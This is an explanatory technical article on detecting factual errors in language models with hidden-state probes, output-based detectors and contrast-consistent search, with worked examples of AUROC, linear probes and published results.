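# Latent-space probes for detecting factual errors in language models

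## Hidden states, output-based detectors and how a detector is scored

Language models sometimes give fluent but wrong answers. Latent-space probing methods detect such answers by using the numbers a model computes while it processes an answer to score how likely that answer is to be false. Output-based detectors use only the model's text or the probabilities attached to its words. Most research on both kinds of method appears under the name "hallucination detection", which also covers a different fault, in which a summary makes a claim that its source document does not support. "Factual error" is the narrower term for an answer that proves false when checked against a reference.

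Such errors are not rare even in better models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a "hallucination rate" of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol one of 55%, both at maximum effort. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the rate comes from 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools. *AA-Omniscience*, the page for the test, defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. So 59% is not the share of all answers that are false. A model with that rate that got 60 questions in 100 right would give about 24 false answers, and the other 16 responses would be partial answers or declined questions. A user would have no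 easy way to tell the 24 false answers from the 60 correct ones.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of one. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens that came before it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

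Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many of the tests, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token answer comes with 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. The text of the answer keeps almost none of this information. Probing assumes that some of what the text leaves out bears on whether the answer is right. That assumption may be wrong, because a model that has learned an incorrect date from its training data may compute its answer the same way it would have with the correct one.

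Anyone who builds a detector has to choose a layer. Early layers stay close to the words themselves and the last ones lean towards predicting the next token, so researchers often look in the middle, but the best layer differs between models and datasets. Trying all 32 layers of a model and reporting the one that did best on the test questions partly fits the detector to the test, so the standard precaution is to choose the layer on separate data. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same stored answers, splits each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets.

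The choice of token matters as well. The vector of the answer's last token can in principle summarise the whole answer, because the model computes it with access to all the earlier tokens. An average over the answer's tokens depends less on one position, but in a long answer the two or three tokens that carry the wrong name or date may have little effect on it. A vector from the end of the question, before the answer is generated, can only show whether the model is likely to get the question right, not whether a given answer is right. Li and colleagues use the average over the answer's tokens as their default, while MIND, one of the detectors in their benchmark, joins that average to the last token's vector and takes both from the final layer. Two probes described as using the hidden states of the same model can therefore be trained on quite different vectors.

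Only someone who runs a model can read its hidden states. That means its developer or, if the weights are published, anyone who downloads them. Customers who use a model through a paid interface get text and, from some providers, token probabilities, so OpenAI could build a probe for GPT-6.2 Astra but its customers could not. This also limits the public evidence, because outsiders cannot check how well a probe would do on the leading closed models. Li and colleagues ran their full evaluation on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, plus selected tests on one with 70 billion. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

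### Detectors that use only the output

The simplest rival is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own answer, token by token. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token) ), for an answer of T tokens.

A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 2.4. If the last token had also had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.16. A high value counts as a warning, but perplexity doesn't distinguish between tokens that are improbable because the fact is doubtful and tokens that are improbable because the phrasing is unusual. A popular misconception in its usual wording will have low perplexity and trigger no warning.

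Length-normalised entropy applies the same idea to several answers to one question, sampled with enough randomness that they can differ. The detector divides each answer's log-probability by its length, averages the results and flips the sign. Without the division, a longer answer would look less likely whatever its content, because its probability is a product of more terms. The formula that Li and colleagues print for their own version omits this division, so unless the stored values were already normalised, their scores under this name partly reflect length.

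Neither method counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer, but semantic entropy does. The detector again samples several answers, then groups them by meaning. A second model judges whether one text follows from another (a task known as natural-language inference), and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The detector sums the probabilities of the answers in each group to get the group's probability p, then computes −Σ p log p over the groups. Suppose that, of five equally weighted answers to a question about Australia's capital, three mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. The groups have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. Li and colleagues weight the answers by their likelihood, or equally where likelihoods are missing.

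SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of a main answer with the sampled answers, on the assumption that a model will not invent the same detail twice. Li and colleagues test two of its several versions. The first matches each sentence of the main answer with the most similar sentence in each sample, and the error score is one minus the average similarity. The second uses an inference model to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts each sentence of the main answer, averages this over the samples, and gives the whole answer the score of its worst sentence. A long answer with a single contradicted claim can therefore get a high error score, which seems right for factual checking. Lexical similarity is a much cruder method that measures how many words the sampled answers share and treats low overlap as a sign of error.

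Detectors that compare samples all miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" five times out of five, the samples agree perfectly and the error score is as low as it can be.

Two more detectors ask the model about its own answer. In self-evaluation, the model receives the question and its proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The error score is one minus the probability it gives to "true". In stated confidence (often called "verbalized confidence" in papers), the model gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the error score is one minus that number. When the reply contains no usable number, Li and colleagues use 0.5.

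| Detector | What it needs from the model | Several sampled answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | No |
| Length-normalised entropy | Text and token probabilities | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Text, preferably with probabilities | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | Yes |
| Lexical similarity | Text | Yes |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of "true", or the verdict as text | No, but one extra query |
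| Stated confidence | Text | No, but one extra query |

Checking an answer by sampling takes several times as much compute as writing it. Li and colleagues generate five extra answers per question, and *The Illusion of Progress* generates ten. It uses these ten only to check a separate answer, which the model writes with very little randomness.

On the other hand, none of these seven detectors needs training. Most hidden-state detectors have a part that must be fitted to data, and many need answers already marked true or false. A probe that beats perplexity has usually been trained on data that perplexity does not need.

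### What an AUROC shows

Every detector in this literature gives each answer an error score, with higher scores for more suspect answers. To evaluate a detector, researchers collect answers already labeled true or false and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. Many papers report it as a percentage.

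It is easy to compute by hand for a small set. Say three false answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true answers have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer at 0.9 outscores all three true ones. The one at 0.6 outscores two of them and falls short of 0.7, and the one at 0.4 does exactly the same. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

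AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of false answers caught against the share of true answers wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold falls. The area under it equals the share of pairs of one false and one true answer in which the false answer scores higher. Because only the order counts, halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC even if the chance of error at a score of 0.9 is far from 90%.

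Anyone who uses a detector has to pick a threshold, though, and the share of its flags that are correct then depends heavily on the proportion of false answers. If 10% of 1,000 answers are false, and the threshold catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly flags 20% of the true ones, the detector flags 70 false answers and 180 true ones. Only 28% of its flags are correct, and it misses 30 false answers.

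Now let half of the 1,000 answers be false and keep the detector and threshold as they were. It flags 350 false answers and 100 true ones, and 78% of its flags are right. The AUROC is the same in both cases, because it compares one false answer with one true answer and ignores how many there are of each. In general, with a proportion b of false answers, a share c of them caught and a share w of true answers wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are right is

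b × c / ( b × c + (1 − b) × w ).

The detector in this example is not bad by the usual measure, AUROC. If its ROC curve were two straight lines meeting at the point for that one threshold, its AUROC would be 0.75.

This is why *The Illusion of Progress* also reports PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) against recall (the share of false answers that are flagged). Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC depends on the proportion of false answers. Random guessing scores about 0.1 when a tenth of the answers are false and 0.5 when half are, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without that proportion. AUROC remains the main measure in most papers, including *OpenHalDet*.

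### Who decides that an answer is false

Computing an AUROC requires a correctness label for every answer. A benchmark may contain tens of thousands of answers, so researchers rarely have people label them and instead automatically compare each one with a reference answer from the dataset.

ROUGE-L does this by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. It then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers into one score. *The Illusion of Progress* follows earlier work in calling an answer correct if the score reaches 0.3. This rule can mislabel answers in both directions. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the shared sequence is one word out of six in the answer and one out of one in the reference. The score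 is 0.29, so the rule marks a correct answer as an error. If the reference is "the Treaty of Paris" and the model writes "the Treaty of Versailles", the wrong answer scores 0.75 and counts as correct.

BLEURT, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, replaces the word count with a small language model trained to predict how people would rate a sentence against a reference. It handles paraphrase better, but it still measures similarity rather than truth, and someone has to choose the score above which an answer counts as correct.

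The newer practice is to give a language model the question, the reference and the answer, and have it judge the answer. Both Li and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify answers as correct, incorrect or refusals. Li and colleagues drop the refusals from the scoring, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. A detector that had only learned to spot the phrase "I don't know" would gain nothing under the first rule but look rather good under the second. The labelling method can also change a detector's AUROC substantially, as *The Illusion of Progress* found when it compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4o mini's labels.

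When a probe is trained on labelled answers, flawed labels distort both its training and its test results, because the probe learns to predict the labels, including their errors. For example, if ROUGE-L gives wordy answers lower scores, a probe can do well by detecting wordiness.

The source of the answers also affects how hard detection is. In *OpenHalDet* the model under test writes every answer, and the detector has to find that model's own mistakes. Much of the earlier probe research instead had the model process ready-made statements, such as true and false sentences about cities, animals or chemical elements. These are convenient because they come with labels and the researcher can make exactly half of them false. But a false sentence from a dataset, such as one that puts a city in a random country, may be one the model would never have produced. The model's hidden states for it might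 then differ from those for a true sentence simply because the text is surprising. A model's own errors are harder to detect because each is an answer to which the model assigned enough probability to generate it.

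## Supervised linear probes

The most direct way to use hidden states is to gather true and false answers and train a classifier on the vectors the model computed for them. Researchers call the classifier a probe because it reads the hidden states without changing the model. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds the results.

### Training a probe

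The researcher starts with a few thousand questions and answers, either from the model or from a dataset, and labels each answer as correct or incorrect. The model then processes each question together with its answer, and the researcher saves one hidden state per answer, usually the last token's at a chosen layer. With 5,000 answers and Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a table of 5,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels. Fitting a linear classifier to it takes seconds. Checking a new answer takes only one weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed.

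There are three common ways to find the weights. The simplest averages the vectors of the false answers, averages those of the true answers, and subtracts:

δ = μ(false) − μ(true)

The error score of an answer with hidden state h is then δ · h, the sum of the products of matching entries. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which dates from 1936, corrects this direction for the way the numbers vary together inside each group:

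w = Σ⁻¹ δ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors after subtracting each group's own mean. Logistic regression doesn't compute the means at all. It looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the labels as probable as possible under the formula

P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Most implementations use L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so keeps weights small unless the data strongly support large ones.

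Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, x and y. Four true answers lie at (0, 1), (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 3), and four false ones at (3, 1), (5, 1), (7, 3) and (9, 3). The true answers have mean (3, 2) and the false ones (6, 2), so δ = (3, 0), and the difference of means ranks the answers by x alone. This correctly orders 13 of the 16 pairs of one true and one false answer, an AUROC of 0.81. One of the three misordered pairs is the false answer at (3, 1), which scores below the true one at (6, 3).

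On its own y is useless, because its average is 2 in both groups. But within each group y rises with x, as it might if both grew with the length of the answer. The variance of x is 5, that of y is 1, and their covariance is 2, which gives

Σ = [5 2; 2 1], Σ⁻¹ = [1 −2; −2 5], w = (3, −6).

The new score is 3x − 6y. The true answers score −6, 0, −6 and 0, and the false ones score 3, 9, 3 and 9, so the AUROC is 1.0. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the same direction here because that direction gives the widest gap between the groups.

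The correction works only while y keeps the same relation to x. If y fell as x rose in a new set of answers, with the true ones at (0, 3), (2, 3), (4, 1) and (6, 1) and the false ones at (3, 3), (5, 3), (7, 1) and (9, 1), the corrected score's AUROC would drop to 0.75, while that of the plain difference of means would stay at 0.81.

### SAPLMA and the true/false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) started much of this work in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* with SAPLMA, a nonlinear detector that feeds the last token's hidden state into a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on true and false statements about five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025)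 repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and came within about a point of both figures. Asking the models directly whether a statement was true gave an accuracy of 56% or less.

For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell made the false statements by putting a random wrong value into a template, which produced easy cases like "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that it fails on negated ones.

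Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote cleaner datasets to test whether language models represent truth along a single direction. The statements are about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, or which of two numbers is larger, and several datasets have a second version with "not" inserted. The statements are simple enough that the models have almost certainly learned whether they are true.

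Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which hidden state to probe. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt containing the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label true or false. They then replaced its hidden states, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the states over the statement's last word and full stop moved the model's answer towards "true", so they took their vectors from there.

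A probe trained on such sentences could be measuring how probable the text is. Truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text had a correlation of 0.85 for the plain city statements but −0.63 for the negated ones, because "Paris is not in France" is false but follows a common pattern of words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. By contrast, probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The truth probes must therefore use something besides plausibility.

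*The Geometry of Truth* also argues for using the plain difference of means. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel other features, so it may miss the direction the model uses for truth. Marks and Tegmark applied the LDA correction only when testing on the dataset they had trained on. In the larger models, difference of means and logistic regression classified about equally well.

The probes differed more when Marks and Tegmark added their directions to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model became as confident as it was for a true statement. With probes trained on city statements and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.33. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.81 and 0.61. But the difference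 of means from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 in the smaller model, although it could not reliably tell true from false, so a direction can change a model's verdict without tracking truth.

A classifier with thousands of inputs might also find a "truth direction" in almost anything. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

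### One shift in means

By 2026, published probes had become elaborate, with components that follow a vector from layer to layer or search for special subspaces. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) examined how much of the signal required such components. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets that supplied both the true and the false answers: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and two collections of dialogue, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

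| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The difference of means only | 0.834 |
| The difference of means and four more directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except the difference of means | 0.499 |

Shrinkage compensates for a shortage of data by blending an unreliable covariance estimate with a much simpler matrix. The covariance matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the TruthfulQA set has only 4,135 answers for estimating them. With shrinkage, LDA recovers 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952, so Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal beyond the mean shift depends on estimating the covariance well. A direct test supports this conclusion, since a neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002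 of logistic regression in all nine combinations.

Removing the difference of means would reduce a linear probe to chance on any dataset, so the 0.499 does not show that the other directions are useless. After the removal, both groups have the same average in every remaining direction, and logistic regression fitted to groups with equal averages returns weights of zero. In the example above, removing x leaves only y, which has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own, even though adding y to x raised the score from 0.81 to 1.0. Lee and colleagues call the mean shift necessary but insufficient.

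They also built twelve more complex alternatives, each meant to test one idea about where the signal lies. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890 in the same setting, compared with 0.952 for plain logistic regression. The twelfth aligns one dataset with another, so it has no score within a single dataset. These alternatives were built as tests and are not tuned versions of published detectors, so beating them is only weak evidence of how well the best complex probe could do. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a penalty much stronger than the software's default raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957.

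The 0.952 score uses the best layer for each combination, chosen after seeing the results. Always using the middle layer gives 0.941, and always using the last layer gives 0.918. Lee and colleagues' own method, LayerMix, selects five layers by cross-validation within the training data and averages their probes. It reaches 0.954, so choosing layers in hindsight did not inflate the result. Scores also rise with model size, from about 0.90 at half a billion parameters to about 0.97 for Llama-3.1-70B.

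### Supplied answers and the model's own

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports even higher scores. Aiersilan used instruction-tuned models from the same three families, quantized to four bits per weight so that they fit on a cheap graphics card, and 400 items from each of four datasets. Linear and multilayer probes all scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, which gives the model a passage of evidence with each question, and between 0.904 and 0.925 on TruthfulQA. The two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.01 on each dataset.

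The test set had about 80 of the 400 items, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Aiersilan also reports the best layer in each case. A single difference of 0.01 therefore means little, but the agreement across twelve combinations is good evidence that the extra layers add nothing here.

The score of 0.997 doesn't show that detecting factual errors is a solved problem, because the study's design favors the probes. The dataset supplies a true and a false answer to each question, and the model reads these answers rather than writing its own. A detector that samples new answers to the question can't tell which of the two supplied answers it is judging, so it scores close to chance however good it is. Aiersilan acknowledges this limitation of the study's sampling detectors, none of which scored above 0.541.

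A false answer in HaluEval-QA conflicts with a passage the model has just read, so a good part of the near-perfect score may come from matching the answer to the passage. That is a different task from recognising a false claim without a source. Aiersilan's measurements of attention entropy, which shows how widely the last token spreads its attention over the earlier text, support this explanation. In the first layer, this one number per answer had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval-QA, but the result did not carry over to the datasets without a passage.

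Supplied true and false answers can also differ in style. GPT-style models wrote the false answers in HaluEval, so a probe can score higher by detecting style if the true answers come from a different kind of source. Lee and colleagues checked length, the most obvious clue. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, and removing its influence changed their results by no more than 0.003. These checks don't rule out an effect from subtler differences in wording.

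Their own pilot on generated answers is more worrying. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the TruthfulQA questions, getting 447 right and 370 wrong. The difference-of-means direction from the supplied pairs scored 0.477 on these answers, whereas a probe had reached 0.943 on the supplied pairs. The direction computed from the generated answers was nearly at right angles to the one from the supplied pairs. A probe trained on supplied pairs may therefore fail on the model's own mistakes, though one trained on those mistakes might still work.

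Azaria and Mitchell had seen a milder drop in 2023. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, their probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%, or 71% with a threshold tuned on held-out sentences. Servedio and colleagues used a harder test, in which the model generated both the training and test answers. They asked the model each question from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. SAPLMA's average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and layer. With these questions, a probe can't score well just by recognising which ones are hard, so its accuracy is probably lower than it would be in practice, where questions vary more in difficulty.

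Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) kept that mix in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They trained plain logistic regression on answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and chose the layer on separate validation data. The AUROC was about 0.76 on TriviaQA for all three sizes, 0.70 to 0.82 on school mathematics problems, and 0.51 to 0.74 on medical questions. They used the default penalty, but Lee and colleagues gained only about 0.02 by strengthening theirs, too little to close the gap to 0.95. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because a TriviaQA answer counted as correct only if it contained a reference answer word for word.

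| Study | Where the answers came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Mostly templates with random false values | 71% and 83% accuracy |
| Marks and Tegmark | Templates, with negated versions | Over 95% accuracy from number comparisons to translations |
| Lee and colleagues | True and false answers supplied by datasets | 0.952 AUROC |
| Aiersilan | True and false answers supplied by datasets | 0.904 to 1.000 AUROC |
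| Servedio and colleagues | The model, on questions it got right about half the time | 55% to 59% accuracy |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | The model, on all questions | 0.51 to 0.82 AUROC |

The studies differ in models, questions and labels, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, every AUROC above 0.9 comes from probing supplied answers, and no plain probe of a model's own answers gets close to 0.9.

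Generated answers also differ from supplied pairs in how much a more complex probe helps. The prompt embedding probes of Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and train them together with the linear probe. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.755 to 0.868 for the largest model. Training on a GPU took about 85 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for the largest model on the mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues' finding that simple probes suffice should therefore not be extended beyond the supplied pairs they tested, a limit they state themselves.

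Mrykhin and Malykh also ran one model's answers through another model. The best detector was usually the one built on the largest model, even when a smaller model had written the answers. Someone without access to a closed model's internals could therefore run its answers through an open model and probe that model. The result also suggests that probes partly pick up the reading model's knowledge of the subject, rather than the writing model's uncertainty.

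### Semantic entropy probes

Correctness labels require reference answers, which are hard to obtain outside benchmarks. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree in meaning, using labels derived from the model's own answers.

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues have the model write one answer with very little randomness and save a hidden state from it. They then sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy from them. They label each entropy "high" or "low", choosing the cut-off that minimizes the sum of squared distances from each group's mean. For entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0, a cut between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a sum of 0.21, while a cut between 0.3 and 0.5 gives 1.25. Logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the hidden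 state. The ten samples are needed only in training, so checking a new answer takes no more computation than with any other linear probe.

Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and did almost as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages.

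Kossen and colleagues expected probes trained on uncertainty to do better on new kinds of question than probes trained on correctness, for two reasons. First, uncertainty is a property of the model, so the hidden states should contain it, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and noisy labels. Second, a correctness probe can learn clues that hold only for its training data. For example, it might learn that the model is bad at one subject, which doesn't help with questions about other subjects.

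To support the first reason, they point out that their probes predicted entropy better than correctness probes predicted correctness. Their results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, weaken this argument. Many of those are yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers with different meanings, and the probe could score highly just by recognising the format. Entropy probes, like correctness probes, can evidently learn clues tied to a dataset.

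On tasks outside the training data, semantic entropy probes beat correctness probes by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on the 0–100 scale) across models and answer lengths. On tasks in the training data, the two performed about equally well. Kossen and colleagues describe the transfer test inconsistently, once as training on all datasets but one and once as training on a single dataset, so it is unclear how varied the probes' training data was. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still worked better.

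Like semantic entropy itself, a probe trained to predict it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, because those errors are labeled "low" in training. More training data does not fix this. A probe trained on correctness would at least have examples of these errors labeled as incorrect.

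## Contrast-consistent search

Semantic entropy probes learn from a model's sampled answers rather than from correctness labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses neither. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Burns and colleagues distrusted both model outputs and human labels. A model that imitates human writing will copy human mistakes, and a model that learns from human ratings can pick up errors the raters miss. Supervised probes need labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer reliably. But if hidden states contain something like a truth value, it has to switch between a statement and its negation, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do that.

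### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS completes each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and exactly one of the two is true. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

Contrast-consistent search needs a pair of texts that give opposite answers, so an answer in the model's own words has to be converted first. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) did this for TruthfulQA in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and ended one copy of the text with "True" and the other with "False".

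The model reads both copies, and the researcher saves the last token's hidden state from each. These two vectors differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. CCS looks for the difference in truth, so it tries to remove the effect of the final word by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector. Burns and colleagues also rescale both groups, which matters less.

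Suppose that, along some direction, a final "Yes" contributes 10 and a final "No" contributes −10, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. For two questions whose right answer is yes and two whose right answer is no, the "Yes" texts have the values 11, 11, 9 and 9, and the "No" texts have −11, −11, −9 and −9. Subtracting each group's average, 10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", leaves 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the "Yes" texts and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the "No" texts. Every true text then has the value 1 and every false one −1, whichever word it ends in.

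This works well only if the right answers are a mix of yes and no. If the right answer is yes for 90 questions out of 100, the "Yes" average rises to 10.8. The 90 true "Yes" texts then end up at 0.2 instead of 1, so a little noise can hide them. If the right answer is always yes, the subtraction removes the truth signal completely.

Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that the method performs worse when trained on unbalanced data. Data for error detection is usually unbalanced, since a model that answers 90% of questions correctly produces nine correct answers for every error.

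### The probe and its two losses

The probe has the same form as logistic regression, with weights w and a constant b. Its output p for a normalised hidden state h is a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues read as the probability that the text is true. Instead of fitting w and b to labels, CCS chooses them to minimise the sum of two losses. With p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text, these are

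consistency loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p₊, p₋)²

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The confidence loss penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. A probe that always outputs 0 would have no confidence loss, but it would label both a statement and its negation false, which the consistency loss penalises. Burns and colleagues average the sum of the two losses over all pairs and minimise it by gradient descent from ten random starts, keeping the probe with the lowest loss.

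To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "yes":

½ (p₊ + 1 − p₋)

The average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is 0.85 when p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p₊ is larger than p₋, which happens exactly when w · (h₊ − h₋) is positive. The constant b drops out, so the classification depends only on the difference between the two hidden states.

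They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, they probed UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52% of the time. The decoder probe gave outputs close to 0.5 but was right 98% of the time.

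Another difficulty is that swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, as the last row of the table shows. Training therefore separates the questions into two groups but does not determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe on the test set with both assignments of "yes" and "no" and reported the higher accuracy. This requires only enough labels to make one binary choice, but it means that even a useless probe never scores below 50%.

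The choice can make a poor probe look much better than it is. Fry and colleagues gave probes with random weights the same advantage, and those probes averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for CCS on the same data.

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to identify the false group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. If the model handles "and" correctly, the group containing this combined statement is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) uses this logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

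### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with about nine prompt wordings for each dataset. Their main baseline, calibrated zero-shot, picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that both answers come out equally often. As an upper limit, they trained logistic regression on the same hidden states with labels. The averages leave out one of the six models, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

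| Model | Model's own choice, calibrated | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the model's own answers.

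T5 accounts for well over half of the four-point gain, and without it the average gain is 1.9 points. The supervised probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the hidden states held much more usable information than CCS found. CCS reached just 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of these models that is decoder-only, like Llama and similar models.

The datasets also have little to do with factual errors, and none of them requires a model to recall a date or a capital city. Two involve judging whether a review is positive or negative, two identifying the topic of a text, two deciding whether one text answers or supports another, and two choosing the more plausible cause, effect or story ending. The last two are BoolQ and a test of physical common sense.

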